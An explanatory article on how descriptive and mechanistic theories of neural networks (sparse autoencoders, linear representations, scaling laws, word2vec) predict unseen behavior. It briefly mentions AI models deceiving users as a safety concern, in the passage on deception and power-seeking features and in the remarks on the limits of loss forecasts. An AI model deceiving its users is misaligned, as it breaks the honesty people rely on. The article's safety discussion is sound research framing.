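# Descriptive and mechanistic theories of neural networks, and which of them predict unseen behavior

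## What is the difference between describing a network's structure and deriving it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, and the people who run it mostly find out what the network can do by testing it afterwards. Theories of neural networks are meant to improve on this. Some describe the structure inside a trained network, such as which parts carry out which computation. Others try to derive that structure from the training data and the training procedure. It isn't obvious which kind better predicts behavior that nobody has yet seen.

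### The parts of a trained network

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to four ingredients. The architecture is the function $f(x;\theta)$, which turns an input $x$ into an output using the weights $\theta$. The data are a collection of examples. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule changes the weights to bring the loss down, and its simplest form is gradient descent:

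$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. A language model takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

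Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training uses a huge, general collection of text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as polite answers to questions. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically are called out-of-distribution.

As an input passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions. This picture is useful because researchers often find that some property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, corresponds to a direction in that space. A property that a network represents in this way is a feature. (Researchers also use the word for the direction itself, an ambiguity that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025),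 in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace to a failure to separate a symbol from what it stands for.)

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its activations with zeros or with an average value and watch what happens to the behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, turn this into a score:

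$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

If accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after an ablation, the necessity of that component would be 0.75.

### Kepler and Newton

Between 1609 and 1619, Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion, which he had found in decades of recorded observations. Planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. The laws summarize those observations but don't explain why planets move this way.

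In 1687 Isaac Newton derived them from his laws of motion and one assumption about gravity, that its pull weakens with the square of the distance. For a circular orbit the third law takes a line of algebra. Gravity has to supply exactly the force that keeps the planet turning, so

$$\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 m r}{T^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $m$ the planet's, $r$ the distance, $T$ the period and $G$ a constant of nature. Kepler's proportionality comes out, and so does the number in front of it, which depends on the mass of the central body. The same formula therefore covers moons around Jupiter, and it would tell an astronomer what to expect around a heavier Sun. Newton's theory also gives the limits of Kepler's laws: planets pull on one another, so no real orbit is an exact ellipse.

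A description can still predict very well while the system keeps running as before. Kepler used his own laws to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi watched it happen from Paris a year after Kepler's death. A derivation is more useful when something about the system changes.

### Where the terms come from

Neuroscientists made a similar distinction before researchers on artificial networks did. Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott opened their textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2001) by distinguishing three types of model. Descriptive models summarize what neurons do, compactly and accurately. Mechanistic models show how nervous systems operate, given their known anatomy and physiology. Interpretive models address why nervous systems operate that way, in terms of what doing so achieves.

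*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) keeps the scheme but renames the last type "normative". Its running example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. An equation relating firing to position is descriptive. A model of the incoming signals and connections that make the cell fire there is mechanistic. A normative model starts from the animal's need to know where it is.

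Neuroscientists have also long accepted that description alone can predict something. Early researchers on synapses, the connections between neurons, fitted exponential curves to data on how a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the timing of electrical spikes in the neurons on either side. According to *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, a review of such work, these curves have some predictive power, though they leave out most of the biophysics that links spikes to changes in the synapse.

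The scheme has to change somewhat for artificial networks. A normative model of a brain has to assume that evolution or learning pushed the brain toward some goal. With an artificial network, engineers chose and ran the training procedure that did this, and they could record every step. Why the network has its structure is therefore a question about training, which one can in principle answer by calculation.

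### Two senses of "mechanism"

Williams and colleagues report that philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized to produce some phenomenon. This definition applies to a neural network in two ways. If the phenomenon is one of the network's outputs, the parts are its internal components and the activity is the computation it runs each time someone enters a question. Training is also a mechanism, whose parts are the data, loss, architecture and learning rule, and the phenomenon it produces is the trained network itself.

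Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, find the same double meaning in the word "algorithm". The neuroscientist David Marr had proposed that one can study any information-processing system at the level of its goal, its algorithm or its physical implementation. Researchers who first applied this to neural networks took "algorithm" to mean the training algorithm. Davies and Khakzar want it to cover the procedure that a trained network carries out, which is much harder to identify.

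Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, mostly studies mechanisms inside the finished model. A standard example is the induction circuit, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. In the text A B C A B, C is a likely next token because it followed B earlier. Two attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, produce this prediction together. One head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so C is marked as coming after B. When the text reaches the second B, the other head finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of C.

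A diagram of those two heads explains the model's output mechanistically, but it doesn't explain why training produced this arrangement. As an account of where the structure came from, it is a description, like Kepler's ellipse. For this reason, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, call most mechanistic interpretability "fundamentally descriptive". Simon and colleagues make the same observation more gently. Both groups are arguing for more research on training, but the observation holds whether or not one agrees with that goal.

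Here, a descriptive theory identifies structure in a trained network or its behavior without deriving why training produced it. A mechanistic theory derives structure or behavior from the statistics of the data, the loss, the architecture or the learning rule. By these definitions, much of mechanistic interpretability is descriptive, despite its name.

Tracking a network during training describes how its structure changes but doesn't derive that structure. Olsson's team examined checkpoints, copies of their models saved along the way, and found that the induction circuit formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. According to Barez and colleagues, the team also built the first head's function directly into the architecture. Models with a single layer then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.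 This is evidence about causes, because the experimenters changed a condition of training and the outcome changed. But it isn't a derivation, which would start from the statistics of text and compute when the circuit should appear.

### Why the difference is one of degree

Newton started from a description. He assumed the inverse-square law because it worked, and declined to guess why it held. The best-known mechanistic model in neuroscience also starts from a description. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's four linked equations show how a nerve impulse arises from changes in a cell membrane, but they presented their account of those changes as "an empirical description", as Levenstein and colleagues point out. Levenstein's team conclude that whether a model is descriptive or mechanistic depends on the problem someone is using it to solve, and that the elements of mechanistic models are often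 descriptive models themselves.

Derivations about neural networks also take some things as given. One explanation of why a network arranges the names of the months in a circle assumes a regularity in how often those names appear near each other. Other derivations assume a network with two layers, or weights that start out very small. Simon and colleagues accept such assumptions as temporary tools but want theorists to eventually explain them from first principles. Biderman and colleagues also expect the unexplained basics of one theory to become results of a deeper one.

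The useful question about a theory is how much structure it assumes and how much it derives. If a model assumes that a network has certain features and then derives how their directions will be arranged, it is descriptive about the features and mechanistic about the arrangement.

### Forecasts and retrodictions

A forecast is a statement about an outcome made before observing it. A retrodiction is an account that fits an outcome already known. Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws was a retrodiction, but it was still impressive because it reproduced so much from so few assumptions. The trouble with retrodiction is that a flexible theory will fit almost anything after enough adjustment, and readers seldom learn how many earlier versions failed.

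Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations of an internal change in a neural network leading to a change in behavior are retrodictions. Researchers take a fully formed mechanism, define a measure of how complete it is, and compute that measure on earlier checkpoints. The measure may well rise before the behavior appears, but the researchers already knew what to look for, and someone monitoring a new model would not.

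A cleaner case comes from Pythia, a family of open language models that Biderman helped build. The team predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found that order made no difference, but later researchers with better methods found the effect. Biderman and colleagues cite the episode as an example of good practice. The hypothesis came before the experiments, so it was a forecast. But it had two chances to succeed, so the later confirmation is somewhat weaker evidence than success on the first test would have been.

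### Four kinds of unseen behavior

Some kinds of unseen behavior are much harder to predict than others. The easiest is how the same model responds to a new input. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knows about those neurons can predict similar failures with other labels. A description of the finished network was enough for this because the network was not retrained.

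Intervening on a model's internals also produces unseen behavior. Every claim about a circuit implies a prediction that removing a particular component will impair a particular ability. Tests of such predictions are less decisive than they look. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention ties part of a network to a function that depends on something else. Other components may also compensate for the one removed, so that a component the ability normally depends on appears unimportant.

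Predicting the effects of a changed training recipe is harder still. Developers might alter the data, its order, the loss or the architecture, or they might fine-tune the model on something new. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should depict women in a given profession as often as official labor statistics record them there. Matching the share of women in the training images to that target doesn't work, and no known training method reliably gives the desired result. Even a perfect map of how the finished model represents gender would not show what share to use, because developers need to predict the behavior of a model that does not exist yet. A derivation should have an advantage over a description here.

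The remaining case is a larger or different model. Biderman's team note that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, they usually don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of the same model trained from another random start. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that the overall mechanisms persist across training and scale while the particular neurons keep changing. So whether a description applies to other models depends on how abstract it is. Some descriptions apply very well, and laboratories routinely predict the loss of a large model from curves fitted to smaller ones.

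### What makes a forecast worth having

Three checks separate a useful forecast from an impressive story. One is whether somebody made the statement first, before the result was in.

Another is whether it beat a simple baseline. Biderman and colleagues report that some popular tools for finding features give plausible-looking results even on a network with random, untrained weights. Plausible results are therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any method with simple alternatives such as random directions or single neurons, and comparing the ablation of a circuit with the ablation of random components of the same size. They also propose measuring what an explanation adds by having some people predict a model's behavior on fresh inputs with the explanation and others without it, then subtracting the unaided success rate from the aided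 one. If people guess correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 72% of the time with it, the explanation adds two percentage points. For forecasts about a new model, the baseline is often the assumption that it will behave like the previous one.

The last check is whether the behavior matters for safety. Average loss is among the most predictable things about a language model, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will deceive its users. Memorization is more relevant, because training data can contain private information. In 2023 Biderman and another group of colleagues asked whether one can tell, before training a large model, which specific sequences it will memorize. Barez and colleagues explain that a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means paying for a full model that leaks the sequence. A forecaster should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid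 a few misses. Biderman's group tried to forecast from smaller models and from partly trained ones, and the partly trained ones did better. The group still judged its method insufficient, and Biderman and colleagues still list the problem as open.

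## What do descriptive theories say, and what can they predict?

The most widely used description of a language model's internals is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which activations are sums of feature directions. Scaling laws are also descriptive, but they relate a model's loss to its size and training data and don't describe its internals. They have a much better record of prediction, though mostly for predicting loss.

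### The linear representation hypothesis

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as an equation:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $x$ is a text and $f(x)$ is the vector of $d$ activations that the network produces for it. Each of the $M$ columns $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the features for tennis, for each player and for a decisive victory would have positive values, and almost all the others would be zero.

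Without this sparsity, the equation would hold trivially, since any vector is a weighted sum of $d$ coordinate directions. There are also far more features than dimensions, so many different lists $z$ would normally give the same activations. Peng and colleagues therefore assume that at most $K$ features are active at once, and that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. If two different sparse lists gave the same activations, their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ directions that cancelled completely. The second assumption rules this out, so the activations determine the features.

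Whether the hypothesis can be refuted depends on how it is stated. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. Experiments have refuted the strong version by showing that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and that numbers lie on a spiral in several other models. Such findings can't refute the weak version, because it allows for features that are not directions. Most of the literature relies on the weak version, often only to justify using linear tools. By the survey's count, the number of new papers using the hypothesis's name rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

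Lee and colleagues want each claim to be local, specifying the model, layer, feature, set of inputs and tolerable error. The claim is then that a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) recovers the feature within that error. These details matter a lot. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Even a perfect readout shows only that the information is present, so testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

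A claim in this form is an improvement because it can be shown to be false, but it is narrow. Success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success in another. A derivation might justify generalizing across models, and theorists have shown that the usual training loss encourages linear structure. However, their proofs apply only to a network's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

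### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The hypothesis doesn't come with a list of features. To get one, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, on the activations of the model they want to study. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They recorded activation vectors $h$ from its middle layer and passed each one through an encoder:

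$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

Every entry $i$ in the dictionary has its own vector $e_i$ and constant $c_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry can be completely inactive. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active entries:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i$$

All of these vectors and constants start out random. Gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

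$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|a_i\|\,\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The penalty includes the length $\|a_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $a_i$ to compensate. A common variant called TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

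Templeton's team trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Over a sample of ten million tokens, 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary stayed inactive, compared with 2% in the smallest.

Such a dictionary amounts to a claim that a few of its entries, added together, approximate any activation vector. Researchers usually also want to claim that each entry stands for something recognizable and that the model computes with these same units. The loss function doesn't reward either property, so Templeton and colleagues had to check for them afterwards by reading the texts that activated an entry and by making entries more active. Making the Golden Gate Bridge entry more active steered the model's output toward the bridge. They also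 found entries for deception and power-seeking, but warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. Finding a deception entry therefore doesn't predict that the model will deceive.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

If dictionary entries were the model's own units, the autoencoder's random starting point (its seed) shouldn't much affect which entries it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries, compared with 42% for the much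 smaller Pythia 160M.

With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of entries still appeared in only one. Some unmatched entries were intelligible. One, which had no counterpart in a second dictionary, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Dictionaries from autoencoders trained with the activity penalty overlapped more than those from TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

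*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. The team trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, probably higher than in Paulo and Belrose's tests because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their rarity.

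The individual unstable entries pointed in different directions in each run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, just as two grids laid at different angles can cover the same field.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most explanations of neural networks are not identifiable. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The plausible features that sparse autoencoders find in untrained networks are also false positives.

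The paper recommends running the whole method on copies of the network with randomized weights, to see whether the trained network stands out. Twenty copies can be enough for a conventional significance test, because a trained network no different from the copies would have a 1/21 chance of ranking first, slightly under 5%.

Passing this test doesn't make a dictionary unique. Several incompatible explanations may all beat the random networks and fit the available data equally well, yet predict different behavior on new inputs. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations. A prediction should rest on a single dictionary entry only if that entry reappears across seeds.

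### Predictions from an assumed structure

Peng and colleagues think a network can have one true set of features, which they call atomic, despite the instability. They assume that $f(x) = Az(x)$ holds exactly and that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ features richly enough. They then prove that no other exact dictionary can have a smaller maximum number of active features, and that any with fewer entries than $A$ must use at least $2K$ active features for some text.

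Real autoencoders are too small to contain every atom and only approximate the activations. The team's main theorem, the recovery principle, covers this situation. Suppose $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary with $m$ entries, let $T(m)$ be the combined probability of all atoms ranked below $m$. A well-trained dictionary then recovers every atom for which

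$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold.

An analogy illustrates why training would favor atoms over convenient mixtures. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" plus a second invented word to remove the sidewalk, so the two invented words save nothing over the original two.

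The guarantee is weak. If atom frequencies fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For $\alpha = 2$, this number grows as the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many atoms. In the team's simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

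Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, and about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries did. It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different text will share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

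The remaining prediction is that, if atoms exist, a broad feature that splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary should eventually return alongside them as the dictionary grows further. This is more surprising, because many researchers had taken splitting to mean that features simply become more specific with size. In one model, a feature for words beginning with "a" activated on 88% of the "ap" words in the smallest dictionary. The closest feature activated on 34% in a 2,048-entry dictionary and 93% in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features, and the theory predicts recovery only if that limit is right.

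These results fit reasonably well with the seed experiments. The theory implies that common features should be stable and rare ones unreliable, and Gerasimov's unstable entries were indeed the rarer ones. As a forecasting success it is modest, though. The predictions went against the prevailing view and could have failed, but they were consistent with results already published, and the same team derived and tested them. They also concern what other dictionaries will contain, which is some distance from what a model will do. (Researchers have tried to forecast behavior from other internal descriptions, such as attention patterns.)

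The same three researchers had earlier asked how many features a layer can hold. In Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the crucial distinction is between activations that are sums of features and features that a later layer can read off linearly. To read feature $i$, a linear probe multiplies the activations by a fixed vector $b_i$:

$$b_i \cdot f(x) = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

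The last sum is interference from other features. If at most $k$ features are active, each with strength at most 1, the interference stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as every overlap $b_i \cdot a_j$ is below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and $m$ of them will satisfy this condition once $d$ is on the order of $k^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better, because linear reading always needs on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions. A nonlinear procedure could work with about $k\log\frac{m}{k}$.

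A layer can therefore store a very large number of features, since squaring $m$ only doubles the dimensions that the construction needs. Having many features active at once takes far more dimensions, because doubling $k$ quadruples the number needed. This is hard to test on a real model when nobody knows its $m$ or $k$. The bounds also cover the worst possible combination of active features, and in typical cases some of the interference should cancel.

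Both pieces of work assume a structure and derive consequences from it. Neither derives that structure from training, and the theorems would apply equally to a network wired by hand. Models of superposition address why training would produce overlapping feature directions. In the terms used here, the atomic theory is descriptive about the language model and mechanistic only about the autoencoders trained on it.

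### Scaling laws

Scaling laws contain no features or circuits. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues demonstrated that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and similar laws soon turned up in other domains. The most common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights (parameters) and $D$ the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of small training runs. $E$ is a floor, the part of the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become.

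The computing power $C$ that a training run uses is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a fixed budget the loss is lowest where a slightly larger model and slightly more data would help equally, which happens when $\alpha a/N^{\alpha} = \beta b/D^{\beta}$. Combining the two conditions gives a law in compute alone, which *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also uses:

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

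In an invented example, three small runs use $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations and reach losses of 3.70, 3.11 and 2.70. The loss dropped by 0.59 and then by 0.41, so each drop is about 0.7 times the one before. If this continues, the next two drops are 0.29 and 0.21, and a run with $10^{22}$ operations should reach 2.20. Subtracting all later drops as well gives a floor of about 1.7. A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes assumes no floor and would predict about 1.97 for the same run, which is much too low.

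Leaving out the floor can also cause errors in forecasts for real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to five of the smaller Pythia models and extrapolated to larger ones. Without a floor, the curve underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats, the usual unit of loss. Including the floor cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to 5.9%. With the floor, the error was 10.2% for a second set of Pythia models, trained on data without duplicates.

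*About Delphi* reports that Marin, a group that builds open models, registered a prediction for the final loss of its largest run before knowing the result. That run used $10^{23}$ operations to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Physicists have had similar success with a model of particle collisions. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law fitted to small runs predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%.

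Percentage errors make these forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because the floor makes up much of the loss and is easy to predict. In the invented example, an error of 0.2% in the total would be an error of about 0.9% in the part that training can still reduce. Even so, the forecasts were made before the models existed, and they are clearly more accurate than assuming that a larger model will have the same loss as the last one.

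Accurate forecasts depend on choosing the small runs well. Many researchers train every small model with the same number of tokens per parameter, so that $D = rN$ for some constant $r$. The last two terms of the law then become $a/N^{\alpha} + (b/r^{\beta})/N^{\beta}$. In practice $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so the data can hardly distinguish the effect of model size from that of training data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit numerically unstable. The fit may be accurate at the usual ratio but badly wrong at another. Its stated uncertainty may not reflect this error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in simulations that standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the range of the fitted data.

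### Forecasting particular abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower its loss without improving at a given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorts 28 tasks by how they depart from a smooth trend. On some, performance gets worse as models improve in general, or rises and then falls. On others, it is too noisy to extrapolate or has no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, performance stays flat and then jumps, so results from small models do not show that a jump is coming. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

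Some newer work is more encouraging. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. They find that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law as long as the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. Using models with up to 17 billion parameters, they predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those they had fitted. That range is useful but far short of the factor of 300 that Marin achieved for loss. Marin also forecasts scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but none of these tests measures whether a model deceives its users or causes harm.

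*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict how other networks will do on particular tasks, based on the probabilities they assigned to individual tokens earlier in training. Its errors stayed low as it predicted further ahead, while those of the standard curves were substantially higher. The network predicts better than a power law, even though it explains less about why an ability appears.

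The training data limits all of these methods. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss tracks ability well when models are trained on the same data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* finds that realistic changes to the training data, validation data or experimental setup can alter this relationship, sometimes so much that the old type of curve no longer fits. A developer who changes the data may therefore need new small runs before extrapolating again.

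## How does the geometry of word embeddings follow from word counts?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. Models that learn only embeddings are far simpler than language models, but they contain some of the same structure. Some directions in the embedding space correspond to properties such as gender, and the embeddings of the months lie on a circle. Theorists can calculate much of this structure from counts of words in the training text. These calculations are mechanistic theories in the sense used here, and they must first explain what the training procedure does with the counts.

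### What word2vec learns

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns embeddings by telling real pairs of words from random ones. The program takes two words that appear near each other in a text, along with $k$ pairs in which it has replaced the second word with a random one. Every word $i$ has a vector $w_i$, and every neighboring word $j$ has a vector $c_j$. The program's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

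$$\sigma(w_i\cdot c_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_i\cdot c_j}}$$

Training raises the dot product $w_i\cdot c_j$ for real pairs and lowers it for random ones. The loss contains nothing about meaning or analogies.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process would end if the vectors had enough dimensions for every pair to have its own independent dot product. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a real pair consists of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_iP_j$ the probability that a random pair does. For one pair with dot product $x$, training maximizes

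$$P_{ij}\log\sigma(x) + k\,P_iP_j\log\sigma(-x)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $P_{ij}\,\sigma(-x) = k\,P_iP_j\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, the solution is

$$w_i\cdot c_j = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \log k$$

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and about 2.08 if they appear together eight times as often as that. Word2vec is therefore trained to factorize a matrix, which means writing a large table of PMI values as dot products of much shorter vectors.

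In practice the vectors never have enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a table of 100 million entries, which vectors of length 200 can only approximate. Levy and Goldberg's formula doesn't give the approximation that training produces. The approximation with the smallest total squared error performs worse than word2vec. On a set of grammatical analogies, their best embeddings of this type, made from a table with the negative entries set to zero, scored 45%, compared with 63% for word2vec. They suspected that the difference arose because word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs.

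### Which approximation training settles on

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found an answer by simplifying the loss before solving it. They replaced it with an approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small, as they are early in training. They also gave each word a single vector for both roles and weighted the pairs so that very common words matter less, which word2vec's usual settings roughly do too. With $x = w_i\cdot w_j$, each pair then contributes

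$$\frac{P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right) + P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j} = \frac14\left(x - M^\star_{ij}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

Like PMI, $M^\star_{ij}$ compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. For a pair that appears together twice as often as chance predicts, the two measures are nearly equal ($M^\star$ is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69). They differ most for pairs that never appear together, for which PMI is minus infinity and $M^\star$ is only −2. Such pairs largely determine a least-squares fit to PMI, whereas no pair can dominate a fit to $M^\star$.

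The problem is now to approximate $M^\star$ as well as possible with vectors of length $d$, and linear algebra has a standard solution. An eigenmode of $M^\star$ is a pattern $v$, with one number for each word, that the matrix only rescales: $M^\star v = \lambda v$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The whole matrix is a sum of these patterns, $M^\star_{ij} = \sum_\mu \lambda_\mu v_\mu(i)\,v_\mu(j)$, and the best approximation keeps the $d$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The embedding of word $i$ is therefore

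$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\right)$$

up to a rotation of the whole space, which changes no distances or angles. A model with a single vector per word can learn only modes with positive eigenvalues. With separate vectors for the two roles, as in word2vec, it can also learn negative ones, and the scale becomes $\sqrt{|\lambda|}$. Training that starts from small weights reaches this solution by learning the modes one at a time, largest first.

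Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. On a standard set of analogy questions, word2vec scored 68.0%, and embeddings computed from $M^\star$ without training scored 66.3%. The least-squares approximation of PMI scored 8.4%, or 50.6% when PMI's negative entries were set to zero. In both word2vec and its simplified version, the top three coordinates corresponded to biography, government and geography.

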